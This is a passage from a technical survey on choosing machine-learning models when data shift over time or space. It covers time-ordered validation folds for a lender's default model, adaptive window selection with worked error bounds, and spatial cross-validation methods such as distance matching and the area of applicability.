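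In their 2026 follow-up, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko tested the choice of validation data more directly. They used eight large tables, seven with a shift over time and one with a shift between search queries, and varied the training set from 10,000 rows to about 10 million. At each size, they trained the models on the same rows but used either in-distribution rows or a separate shifted set to tune them and decide when to stop training. For the seven tables with a shift over time, the shifted set came from a later period. Because the training rows were identical, fresher training data can't explain any difference in the results.

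With small training sets, the choice of validation data made little difference to performance on the shifted test set. With about a million rows or more, validating on in-distribution data could worsen performance on the shifted test set even as in-distribution performance kept improving. The effect was clearest for neural networks on weather, flight delays and restaurant cooking times, and milder for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method.

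Network size may be one reason. In a sweep of 95,700 networks, in-distribution validation favoured larger networks, more strongly as the training set grew, but on the shifted data, networks with around 100,000 parameters did about as well as any on most of the tables.

This also fits Cai and Ye's results, since their data sets had between 28,000 and 424,000 rows, and random validation does little harm at those sizes. The source of the validation data matters less for a lender with a few hundred thousand loans than for one with several million.

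Another experiment by Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko shows that recent rows are useful for training as well as for choosing a model. TabPFN-3.5 is a pretrained model that takes labelled rows as input instead of training on them. When it had few older rows, adding 5,000 to 40,000 recent rows improved its predictions considerably. But its predictions eventually got worse as the number of older rows grew. An ordinary network that used the recent rows only for tuning and deciding when to stop training was generally more stable. The researchers suggest that such networks could benefit from refitting, which would use the recent rows for training too.

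### Evidence from time-series forecasting

Forecasters have long disagreed about whether validation must follow time order. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, found that the theoretical flaws of cross-validation did no practical harm and that using it made model selection more robust. They recommend a blocked form, where each validation set is an unbroken stretch of time. With six six-month blocks, for example, each block is the validation set once, and the model trains on the other five, including later ones. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction*, argue that even ordinary cross-validation can be valid in the usual machine-learning set-up, where a model predicts each value from the values just before it.

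Results differ for non-stationary series, whose distribution changes over time. For these, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, in *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019), got the best estimates of a model's error from a hold-out repeated at randomly chosen dates, which is close to rolling-origin evaluation. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) points out that earlier comparisons had looked at how well the methods estimate error, not at whether they pick the right model.

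Loan records are also not a time series in this sense, because each row is a separate borrower. *Beyond IID* treats the two kinds of problem separately for that reason, but it borrows blocked cross-validation for its dated tables. It compares validation folds split by time or group with random folds for three types of model. The random folds gave worse test results in almost all cases, although one of the three, ExtraTrees, hardly changed. The final predictions averaged the models from all folds, so both versions had trained on the whole period, and fresher data can't explain the difference. But the comparison pools dated tables with grouped ones, such as records from different hospitals, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from splitting by time.

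### A split for 36 months of data and a six-month horizon

Suppose the lender counts a loan as defaulted if the borrower misses payments in the loan's first six months. At the end of month 42, the lender knows the outcomes of loans made in months 1–36. It will use the chosen model in months 43–45 and then choose again. Month 1 was a January, so months 43–45 are July to September.

A reasonable design uses four origins, each with a six-month gap and a validation period as long as the period of use:

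| Fold | Train | Skip | Validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–18 | 19–24 | 25–27 (January–March) |
| 2 | 1–21 | 22–27 | 28–30 (April–June) |
| 3 | 1–24 | 25–30 | 31–33 (July–September) |
| 4 | 1–27 | 28–33 | 34–36 (October–December) |

In each fold, the candidates train only on loans whose outcomes the lender would have known when the validation period began. The four validation periods cover a full year, so the result doesn't depend on a single season, and fold 3's validation period covers the same calendar months as the planned use. An earlier origin would leave less than half of the data for training, and *Beyond IID* rejects such splits as unrepresentative.

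The lender trains every candidate four times and compares the average scores, weighting the folds equally for now. It should also look at each fold separately. A candidate that wins three folds by 1 point and loses fold 3 by 2 points is ahead on average, but it lost in the season the lender will face next. The lender can't also use these scores to test the selection rule, because that test needs later periods that played no part in the choice.

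The lender then refits the selected model on months 1–36. Without this step, the model from fold 4 would go into use 15 months after its last training loan. Refitting cuts the gap to six months, the shortest possible when outcomes take six months to appear.

The design needs to change if the lender introduced a new loan policy at the start of month 31. Folds 3 and 4 would show how candidates trained under the old policy perform under the new one, but the refitted model will have six months of new-policy loans to learn from. The lender can add a fifth fold that trains on months 1–33 and validates on 34–36 without a gap. This uses outcomes the lender would not have known at the time, so the accuracy will probably be too high to serve as a forecast. But it is the only fold that shows which candidates learn quickly from a few months of new-policy loans.

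## Choosing how much past data to average, and how far ahead the estimate holds

So far the lender has given equal weight to its four folds, which together cover a year of validation loans. It could instead use only the latest fold, or go back further than a year. A short window contains few loans, so its scores are noisy, but a long one includes loans made under conditions that may no longer apply.

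Suppose the lender sets aside 2,000 validation loans a month, and two of its models disagree on 10% of them. The measured gap between their error rates has a standard error of 0.7 points over one month, 0.2 points over 12 months and 0.1 points over 36. If the true gap moves by 0.1 points every month in the same direction, the 12-month average is 0.55 points behind the current gap and the 36-month average is 1.75 points behind. A window of about four months would minimize the sum of the two errors, but the lender could work that out only if it knew how fast the gap was moving.

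### The adaptive rolling window

Han and colleagues choose the window from the data. They divide time into periods, such as months, and set aside a random part of each period's examples for validation. Let $u_{j,i}$ be a model's loss on validation example $i$ of period $j$, and let $\mu_j$ be its expected loss in that period. The goal is to estimate $\mu_t$, the expected loss in the latest period. The average over the last $k$ periods, which contain $n_k$ examples, is

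$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{s=0}^{k-1}\sum_i u_{t-s,i}$$

Two terms limit its error. The bias term is the largest difference between the expected loss in the latest period and in any other period of the window:

$$\phi(k)=\max_{0\le s<k}|\mu_{t-s}-\mu_t|$$

The noise term shrinks as the window gains examples:

$$\psi(k)=\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{2c}{n_k}}+\frac{2cM}{3n_k}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the average variance of the losses within each period, $M$ is the width of the range of possible losses, and $c=\log(2/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the window average is within $\phi+\psi$ of $\mu_t$.

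Nobody can compute either term exactly, because both depend on unknown distributions. For the noise, Han and colleagues substitute the sample standard deviation $\hat v_k$ and use a larger second term:

$$\hat\psi(k)=\hat v_k\sqrt{\frac{2c}{n_k}}+\frac{8cM}{3(n_k-1)}$$

For the bias, they compare the window's average with that of every shorter window:

$$\hat\phi(k)=\max_{i\le k}\Bigl(|\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_i|-\hat\psi(k)-\hat\psi(i)\Bigr)_+$$

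The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If two averages differ by more than their noise can explain, the excess is evidence that the loss has changed. The method uses the window $\hat k$ with the smallest $\hat\phi+\hat\psi$.

### Comparing models

To compare two models, Han and colleagues run the same procedure on the difference between the models' losses on each example. The sign of the resulting estimate decides which model to keep. Changes that affect both models equally cancel out, so loans from before a recession can still help choose between them. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, make the same point and add that each pair of models can have its own window.

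Suppose the lender is comparing a boosted-tree model with a neural network at the end of month 42, when it knows outcomes only for loans made through month 36. The lender introduced a new loan policy at the start of month 31. The gap in the table is the trees' error rate minus the network's, in percentage points, so a negative gap favours the trees. The noise column uses $M=0$ and $\delta=0.1$, the settings in Han and colleagues' experiments. The full method would check every window length, but this example uses five.

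| Window | Average gap | Noise $\hat\psi$ | Bias $\hat\phi$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −2.3 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 3 months | −1.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | −2.1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 12 months | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| 36 months | 1.3 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 2.69 |

The 12-month average differs from the 6-month one by 2.1 points. Noise could account for up to 1.21 of those points, so the estimated bias is 0.89. The method averages the last six months, exactly the period since the policy changed, and picks the trees. If it had averaged all 36 months, it would have picked the network.

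The result depends on the settings. The guarantee described below requires a much smaller $\delta$ and the true value of $M$, which is 2 for a difference between two error indicators. With those settings and an overall failure probability of 10%, the noise terms for 6 and 12 months rise to 1.47 and 0.97. The method then can't detect the change between the two windows, so it uses the 12-month window, in which the models are tied. The method reacts faster to change with the settings from the experiments, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

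The theory also assumes that examples are independent, but loans made in the same month are exposed to the same economic conditions. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) proposes a related method that allows for dependent observations. The method uses resampling to test whether a window's losses differ too much from those of shorter windows, and keeps the longest window that passes. In simulations and on financial data, it had lower total forecast loss than fixed windows or the full history.

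For more than two candidates, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament. They pair the candidates, keep the winner of each pair, and repeat until one is left. Five candidates need four comparisons over three rounds. The tournament's guarantee assumes squared-error loss and an unchanging distribution of inputs, so it does not cover covariate shift.

Capponi and colleagues remove the condition on inputs and change the tournament. They draw one candidate at random and compare it with all the others. Those that beat it go on to the next round, and if none does, it wins. The expected number of comparisons still grows only linearly with the number of candidates, and the bound is tighter by a logarithmic factor.

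### What the guarantee promises

For the estimate of a single loss, Han and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\mu_{\hat k}-\mu_t|\;\lesssim\;\min_{k\le t}\bigl\{\phi(k)+\psi(k)\bigr\}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant and a factor that grows with the logarithms of $t$ and $1/\delta$. The error is not much larger than the error bound for the best window. Identifying that window would require knowing how the loss had changed, so statisticians call this guarantee an oracle inequality. "Oracle" here refers to knowledge of the best window, whereas oracle selection uses target labels to find the best model.

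For the core of the proof, suppose the noise bounds hold for all windows at once, and take any window $k$ shorter than the chosen one.

1. The average over window $k$ is within $\phi(k)+\hat\psi(k)$ of the true loss.
2. By the definition of $\hat\phi$, the chosen window's average is within $\hat\phi(\hat k)+\hat\psi(\hat k)+\hat\psi(k)$ of window $k$'s average.
3. The chosen window has the smallest sum, so $\hat\phi(\hat k)+\hat\psi(\hat k)\le\hat\phi(k)+\hat\psi(k)$.
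4. The estimated bias $\hat\phi(k)$ is at most $2\phi(k)$, because no two averages of expected losses within the window can differ by more than that.

Adding these up gives an error of at most $3[\phi(k)+\hat\psi(k)]$. A similar argument covers longer windows.

If the loss was stable for the last $K$ periods and very different before, the method is about as accurate as averaging those $K$ periods, without needing the date of the change. When choosing between two models, the same kind of bound applies to the chosen model's excess loss, but it uses the gap between the two models' losses instead of a single model's loss.

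### A worked example with slow drift

Suppose the expected loss changes by at most $\Delta$ from one period to the next, and each period has one validation example. The bias over $k$ periods is then at most $(k-1)\Delta$. With the constants in the noise term set to one, the bound is

$$(k-1)\Delta+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}$$

The bound is smallest when the window is $k=(2\Delta)^{-2/3}$ periods long, where $\Delta$ is the drift per period. For a drift of 0.001, that window is about 63 periods and the bound is about 0.19.

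| Window | Bias | Noise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.316 | 0.325 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.177 | 0.208 |
| 63 | 0.062 | 0.126 | 0.188 |
| 126 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.214 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 1.031 |

Using a window half or twice the best length raises the bound by only 11% to 14%, so a rough choice is good enough. The best achievable bound grows with the cube root of the drift. Drift ten times as fast would shrink the best window to about 14 periods and roughly double the bound, to 0.40. Han and colleagues' method achieves this cube-root rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing $\Delta$.

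### Results on real data

Han and colleagues tested the method on two real tasks. The first was to estimate, for each of 200 weeks, the share of machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv that were about deep learning. Each week had 15 papers for training and five for validation. The five candidates were averages of the training data over windows of different lengths.

The second task was to predict apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months, using 211,432 sales. Random forests and XGBoost, each trained on five window lengths, gave ten candidate models. The table compares the adaptive window with fixed validation windows, and lower scores are better.

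| Validation window | Paper topics: excess squared error (×10⁻³) | Dubai prices: squared error of log price |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods (all history) | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window avoided the large errors of the worst fixed windows, though it was not the best on either task. On the paper topics, its error was about 40% above the best window's and 64% below the worst's. A fixed window of 16 periods did just as well on both tasks, but nobody could have known that in advance. Long windows worked better for the topics because they drifted slowly, and short ones worked better for Dubai prices, which changed abruptly.

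### Beyond the latest labelled period

In both experiments, the test examples came from the same week or month as the newest validation examples. The method estimates loss in the current period, but the lender needs the loss in a later one. Under bounded drift, the loss can change by at most $\Delta$ in each further period, so the bound for a horizon of $h$ periods is

$$|\hat\mu_k-\mu_{t+h}|\;\le\;(k-1)\Delta+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}+h\Delta$$

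In the slow-drift example, a horizon of 50 periods adds 0.05 to the bound, raising it from 0.19 to 0.24. The extra term doesn't depend on $k$, so the best window is still about 63 periods, and using more past data can't reduce the added error.

The same reasoning shows how long a choice between models remains safe. Suppose the lender assumes that the gap between the trees and the network changes by at most 0.1 points a month. The trees lead by 2.1 points. Subtracting 0.71 for noise and 0.5 for drift within the six-month window leaves 0.89 points, enough to cover eight full months of further drift. The lender will use the model seven to nine months after its last labelled loans, so the choice is safe only for the first two of those three months.

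The lender's records also contradict a limit of 0.1 points a month, because the gap moved by about four points when the loan policy changed. If another break like that happens after month 36, the formula doesn't limit the error. A model whose error rate was 10% in the latest period could have any error rate from 0% to 100% in the next. The adaptive window doesn't help with this, because it can only drop data from before a break that has already happened.

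Capponi and colleagues apply the method to a future period. Their bias term compares the gap in each past period with the gap in the coming one, so even for the shortest window it includes the unseen change from the latest period to the next. But the computable substitute for this term compares only windows of past data, so it cannot show how large that change will be.

They tested this version on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, predicting one month ahead. They measured $R^2$, the proportional reduction in squared error compared with always forecasting zero. The adaptive method reached an $R^2$ of 0.049, 14% higher than the best fixed-window alternative and more than double that of a method that validated only on recent data.

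| Recession | Adaptive method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.027 | 0.009 for the shortest fixed window; negative for medium and long ones |
| 2001 | 0.125 | 0.117 for the best long window; 0.071 for cross-validation |
| 2008 | 0.041 | 0.039 for the best long window |

The lead over the best long window in 2001 and 2008 was small, but a long window would have been a bad choice in 1990. This is better evidence for the lender than the Dubai result because the test months came after all the training and validation data, but it still covers a horizon of only one month.

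Choosing a training window for each candidate involves the same trade-off. In each of the three recessions, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months did better in more than half of the industries than a random forest trained on all past data. A flexible model needs more data, so its training window has to go further back. The lender's candidates can therefore include versions of the same model trained on different windows.

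### Performance in later periods

The Wild-Time benchmark shows how much accuracy can change over longer horizons. Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods on its six tasks: standard training, four methods that train on successive periods in order, five designed to find patterns that hold across periods or examples, two that pretrain on images without labels, and parameter averaging. They tuned the methods using held-out examples from the training years. None of the other 12 methods was consistently better than standard training.

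The table gives the ID and later scores of standard training. Its last three columns, derived from the published averages for all the methods, show the result of picking the method with the best ID score.

| Task | Standard training, ID to later | Method with the best ID score | Regret of picking it | Rank correlation between ID and later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 to 79.5 | Parameter averaging | 0 | 0.28 |
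| Satellite images | 58.1 to 54.1 | Standard training | 0 | 0.75 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 to 61.3 | EWC (trains in time order, but penalises changes to important parameters) | 0 | 0.61 |
| Hospital deaths (AUROC × 100) | 90.9 to 72.9 | Standard training | 5.1 | −0.15 |
| News headlines | 79.4 to 70.4 | Parameter averaging | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Subjects of academic papers | 53.8 to 45.9 | Standard training | 4.5 | 0.28 |

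The average drop for standard training is 11.5 points, although the paper's abstract gives 20%. These drops are probably larger than typical, because Yao and colleagues tried several split dates for each task and kept the one with the largest drop.

The size of the drop is little help in judging whether ID scores select the right method. On the yearbook portraits, standard training lost 18.5 points, yet the method with the best ID score was also the best later. On the academic papers, the drop was less than half as large, but the method with the best ID score later scored 4.5 points below the best one. The regret on hospital deaths is weak evidence, because standard training's later score had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs. That standard deviation was only about 1 point on the academic papers, so the regret there is unlikely to be due to chance. The trade-off Teney and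 colleagues found on the same papers also supports this.

The length of the validation window may explain part of that regret. The ID score for the academic papers is an average over ten years, 2007 to 2016, while the later papers date from 2017 to 2022. The four methods that train in time order scored 50.2% to 50.4% on the later papers, compared with 45.9% for standard training, but their ID scores were about 2 points lower. Training in time order favours the most recent years, and a ten-year average gives those years little weight. Validating on 2015 and 2016 alone might have reversed the choice, but the published averages don't show whether it would.

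Madaan and colleagues, who found that no combination of past versions consistently beat the latest model, trained each version on one period's data, starting from the parameters of the previous version. Besides averaging the versions, they tried shrinking the latest parameters towards zero and extending the latest change:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

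Here $\theta_t$ are the latest parameters, $\Delta t$ is the time between versions, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They chose $\alpha$ without future data, using the value that would have worked best one period earlier. The table shows average accuracy over the following years.

| Model | Portraits, next 10 years | Headlines, next 3 years | Academic papers, next 6 years | Satellite images, next 6 years |
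|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of past versions | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extended trend | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| Trained on all data so far | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |

Shrinking the parameters slightly helped on news text, but on these four data sets it was best not to shrink them. Extending the trend always did worse than using the latest version, even though the step size was chosen by testing on past data, so a rule that worked for the last step can fail on the next.

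These results support including a recently updated version among the lender's candidates. They don't show that recent data is always better, because training on all the data so far did slightly better on the satellite images. The latest version also retains some of what it learned from earlier periods, since each version started from the one before. The results compare only versions of one network, so they can't help the lender choose between boosted trees and a neural network.

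### Outdated models and harder data

Later data may also be harder for any model, even one trained on them. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, a 2026 workshop paper, separate the two causes by dividing an old model's accuracy in a later year by that of a model trained on the later year:

$$g(t,\tau)=\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

Here $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy in year $\tau$ of a model trained in year $t$. Models trained on yearbook portraits from around 1970 fell from about 99% accuracy to 77% on later portraits, which was still about 90% of the accuracy of retrained models. The retrained models must therefore have scored roughly 86%, so accuracy would have fallen by about 13 of those 22 points even with up-to-date training.

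Yao and colleagues concluded that difficulty did not cause the drops, because accuracy on the later portraits rose to 94.6% when they trained on data from all periods. But their later test set contains every example from those years, and the training portion of each year is 90% of its examples. If they merged those portions, the model had already trained on most of its test examples, and its high accuracy is weak evidence about difficulty. On hospital readmission, adding the later data lowered accuracy instead, from 61.3% to 57.2%.

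Iovine and colleagues also use the ratio to measure how long a model stays usable, by counting the years until the ratio falls below a chosen threshold. On satellite images, with a lenient threshold of 60%, a network fine-tuned on each year in turn lasted 5.1 years on average, and a method that combines self-supervised features with a streaming classifier lasted 2.9 years. Their ID accuracies were almost the same, at 32.5% and 32.8%, but their later accuracies were 27.1% and 21.3%, so choosing the method with the higher ID accuracy would have lowered later accuracy by 5.8 points.

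Harder data alone need not cause such a reversal. Suppose a share $q$ of next year's loans has outcomes that no model can predict better than a coin toss, and the other loans are as predictable as before. A model with accuracy $a$ would then have accuracy

$$(1-q)\,a+\tfrac{q}{2}$$

With $q=20\%$, models at 90% and 88% fall to 82% and 80.4%. The gap narrows from 2 points to 1.6, but the order stays the same, so choosing the model that did better on old loans has no regret. The order can change if one model handles the harder loans much better than the other.

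## Holding out places and sites

Labelled records often show where and when each example was collected. If a model will be used in a new place, an analyst can validate the candidates in places that supplied no training data, much as a time-based split validates them on later data. The hard part is deciding how far the validation places should be from the training data. Researchers who map forests, soils and air pollution have argued about this at length.

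### Why random splits mislead on maps

Measurements made close together tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Two forest plots a kilometre apart usually share their soil, rainfall and logging history, so they hold similar amounts of wood. A random split can put plots from the same stand of trees in both the training and validation sets. A flexible model can then score well by predicting values close to those of neighbouring training plots, even if it has learned nothing about how rainfall or soil affects growth. Bursts of wildlife photographs cause the same problem, but the similarity between plots fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at a clear point, as a burst does.

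A semivariogram shows how quickly it fades. For a quantity $z$ and pairs of locations a distance $h$ apart, it plots

$$\gamma(h)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(z(s)-z(s+h))^2\bigr]$$

The curve starts low, because neighbours differ little, then rises and levels off at a distance called the autocorrelation range. Two points separated by more than this range are no more alike than points even farther apart.

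Three procedures keep close neighbours of the validation points out of training:

- **Spatial blocks.** The analyst divides the area into squares or clusters of neighbouring points, holds out one block at a time and trains on the rest.
- **Buffered leave-one-out.** The analyst validates on a single point after removing every training point within a chosen radius, then repeats this for many points. Each point needs its own model, so the procedure is slow.
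- **Leave-one-region-out.** The analyst holds out a whole province, country or catchment, with borders that come from outside the data.

Analysts usually set the block size or radius slightly above the autocorrelation range.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured how much the split can matter. They used forest inventories from five central African countries, covering 11.8 million trees, and averaged the biomass over one-kilometre squares, of which 28,225 remained after filtering. They trained a random forest to predict biomass from nine satellite measurements and 27 climate, terrain and soil variables. Biomass had an autocorrelation range of about 120 km, so for the spatial validation they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each at most 150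 km across.

| Validation | $R^2$ | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial, 44 clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass. The model explained half of the variation under the random split but was barely better than a constant prediction under the spatial split.

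In buffered leave-one-out on 1,000 squares, $R^2$ fell from 0.50 with no buffer to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. The clusters gave about the same result as a 50 km buffer, which suggests that they were too small. Squares near the edge of a cluster still had training data close by.

A second random forest that used only the squares' coordinates did about as well as the full model at every buffer radius. The 36 predictors were also enough to locate a square to within about 25 km. The full model therefore seems to have worked mostly by inferring each square's location. The usual diagnostic, which looks for spatial patterns in the model's errors, found none after random validation, so it would not have exposed the problem.

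An analyst choosing by random validation would prefer either random forest to the constant by about 25 tonnes per hectare, but the choice would make no difference 100 km from the nearest plot. Ploton and colleagues also found that overfitting was less obvious when they fitted linear models to the same data, so a random split may exaggerate the lead of flexible models over simple ones.

### The objection that spatial validation is too pessimistic

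Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues reply in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) that a map's accuracy is an average over all its pixels, including those close to a sample plot. Blocks and buffers test the model only far from its training data, so they leave out the pixels that are easier to predict.

To test this, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could compute any model's real error. They drew samples of 500 cells in three ways, repeated each 500 times, and trained a random forest on every sample. Random validation was nearly unbiased when the cells lay on a regular grid or came from a simple random sample, but too optimistic when they came in clusters. Spatial blocks and buffered leave-one-out were too pessimistic, and the buffered version severely overestimated the error under all three designs.

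The buffer's radius was 350 km, slightly more than the autocorrelation range. In a study area of 928 by 1,642 km, a full circle of that radius covers a quarter of the map. The buffer excludes most of the training cells whose climate and vegetation resemble those at the validation point, so the model has to extrapolate in a way it rarely needs to when producing the finished map.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend validating on a probability sample, which means choosing new sites at random from the whole map, each with a known chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate however strong the autocorrelation is, because choosing sites at random makes their errors independent. But it requires labelled data from the target, so using it for model selection amounts to oracle selection.

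### Filling in a map or predicting a new region

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found random validation too optimistic for clustered data, and the African plots were clustered because they came from logging concessions separated by large unsampled areas. Ploton and colleagues asked how well the model predicts far from any plot, which spatial validation measures. Wadoux and colleagues wanted a map's average accuracy across its whole area, and random validation measures this if the samples are spread evenly.

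The distinction affects which model an analyst should choose, as well as the accuracy they should report. Suppose one candidate mostly interpolates between nearby plots and another relies on rainfall and soil. The interpolator may be better for pixels 5 km from a plot, but in a region 300 km away it has no nearby plots to interpolate from. Random validation would wrongly favour the interpolator for the distant region, and a 150 km buffer would wrongly favour the other model for the nearby pixels.

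Many real tasks lie between interpolation and extrapolation, which Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) describe as a continuum in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*. A large gap between clusters of plots can be as hard to predict as a new region, even though it lies inside the sampled area. They recommend methods that adapt the split to the locations where the model will make predictions.

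### Matching validation distances to prediction distances

The best-known method of this kind is nearest-neighbour distance matching, which Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*. It starts with leave-one-out cross-validation. If validation points have close training neighbours more often than prediction locations do, it removes some of those neighbours until the two sets of nearest-neighbour distances match. By default, the software keeps at least half of the training points in every fold (R Documentation, *nndm*).

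Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted the idea to larger data sets by using $k$ folds. Let $G_{\text{pred}}(r)$ be the share of prediction locations with a training point within distance $r$, and $G_{\text{val}}(r)$ the share of validation points with one when their own fold is held out. The mismatch is

$$W=\int\bigl|G_{\text{val}}(r)-G_{\text{pred}}(r)\bigr|\,dr$$

If there are as many validation points as prediction locations, $W$ is the average absolute difference between matching entries in the two lists of distances, each sorted from shortest to longest.

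For example, suppose eight air-quality sensors stand along a road at kilometres 0, 1, 6, 7, 30, 31, 36 and 37. They are in four villages across two districts, with two sensors in each village. The analyst wants predictions for eight schools at kilometres 3, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 34 and 40. The distances from the schools to their nearest sensors, from shortest to longest, are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 11 km.

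| Held out at a time | Distance from each held-out sensor to the nearest training sensor (km) | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 |
| One village | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 |
| One district | 23, 23, 24, 24, 29, 29, 30, 30 | 21.5 |

Holding out one sensor makes the test too easy, because its paired sensor is always a kilometre away, and holding out a district makes it far too hard. Holding out villages gives the best match, but it never tests distances as short as 2 km or as long as 11 km.

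The full algorithm automates this comparison:

1. It tests whether the training points are clustered relative to the prediction locations. If not, it returns ordinary random folds.
2. Otherwise, it groups the training points by location into clusters, trying up to 100 different numbers of clusters.
3. For each grouping, it merges the clusters into $k$ folds and computes $W$.
4. It keeps the folds with the smallest $W$.

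In their 2024 tests on simulated data for the Iberian Peninsula, Linnenbrink and colleagues found that the matched folds gave reasonably reliable error estimates for all five arrangements of training points, from regular to strongly clustered. The estimates tended to be more accurate when $W$ was lower, and $W$ explained at least 60% of the variation in accuracy. In a second simulation, covering all of Europe, $W$ explained only 28%, and the matched folds gave estimates that were too optimistic for strongly clustered samples. On 4,000 clustered points, the $k$-fold version took 1.2 minutes and the leave-one-out version took 4.8 days.

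Milà (2026), in *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, applies both versions to weather and pollution stations in Spain. The 195 temperature stations are spread fairly evenly, so matching changed almost nothing and $R^2$ stayed at 0.91. The 124 fine-particle stations are clustered, and matching lowered $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.19, although it removed an average of only about four of the other 123 stations for each station validated.

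These experiments measured how well each method estimates a model's error, but not regret. Linnenbrink and colleagues left the question of how matching affects hyperparameter tuning for later work. The case for using matching to choose a model is therefore an argument by analogy: a candidate that performs best at the distances the map requires should also perform best on the map. Matching also requires the prediction locations in advance, so it can't help an analyst who doesn't yet know where the model will be used.

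### Where a validation score applies

The 2026 comparison by Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with four arrangements of training points and 100 runs of each. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for random, uneven and clustered samples within the mapped area. When the model predicted a separate region, random validation, spatial blocks and distance matching were all too optimistic. Blocks and matching produced distances between training and test points much closer to those in the actual prediction task than random folds did, but the new region also had conditions absent from the training data, which no split of that data could reproduce.

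Meyer and Pebesma had proposed a way to find such places. The area of applicability, which Meyer and Pebesma (2021) define in *Predicting into unknown space*, is the part of a map where the inputs resemble the training data closely enough for the validation score to apply. The calculation uses the predictors and ignores geographic distance:

1. Standardise each predictor and multiply it by its importance $w_j$ in the model, so that differences in predictors the model ignores don't count.
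2. For a new location $k$, find the distance to the most similar training point and divide it by the average distance $\bar d$ between training points. This gives the dissimilarity index:

$$DI_k=\frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_i\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_{kj}-x_{ij})^2}$$

3. Compute the same index for every training point, using only points in other validation folds as possible neighbours.
4. Take the largest of these values as the threshold, after removing outliers. A new location with a higher index lies outside the area of applicability.

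In the paper's illustration, the average distance between training points is 124.1. One training point is 90.28 from its nearest neighbour in another fold, so its index is 90.28 / 124.1, or 0.73. A new location is 114.05 from the nearest training point, so its index is 0.92. This is above the threshold, so the validation score doesn't apply to that location.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks across Europe. The true error agreed with the validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it. In one task with 50 random training points, the validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it.

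The threshold depends on the validation folds, so an optimistic score comes with a small area. In one case, with 500 points tightly clustered around 50 locations, random validation gave an error of 0.019 and holding out whole clusters gave 0.036. The true errors within the corresponding areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so both scores were roughly right, but the one from random validation applied to a much smaller part of the map.

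A single close training point can still put a location inside the area. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025, *Estimation of local training data point densities*) therefore count the training points within the threshold. In a simulation with clustered samples, error predictions based on this count explained 71% of the variation in true error, compared with 40% for the dissimilarity index. With random samples, the figures were 74% and 57%.

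Their random sample also shows that validation can underestimate the error even when the points are spread evenly across the map. With 100 points, the validation error was 0.05, but the true error across Europe was 0.10. Inside the area of applicability, which covered 90% of the map, the true error was 0.044. The remaining tenth must therefore have had an error of about 0.3, enough to double the overall error.

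The area of applicability can mislead an analyst who is comparing candidate models. The importance weights come from each model, so two candidates usually have different areas, and their validation scores then describe different parts of the map. A fairer comparison would use only the overlap between the areas and treat the rest as unknown. The index also can't detect concept shift, such as the change in how jobs relate to income from one US state to another, because it is calculated only from inputs.

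### Separate sites and the DomainBed criteria

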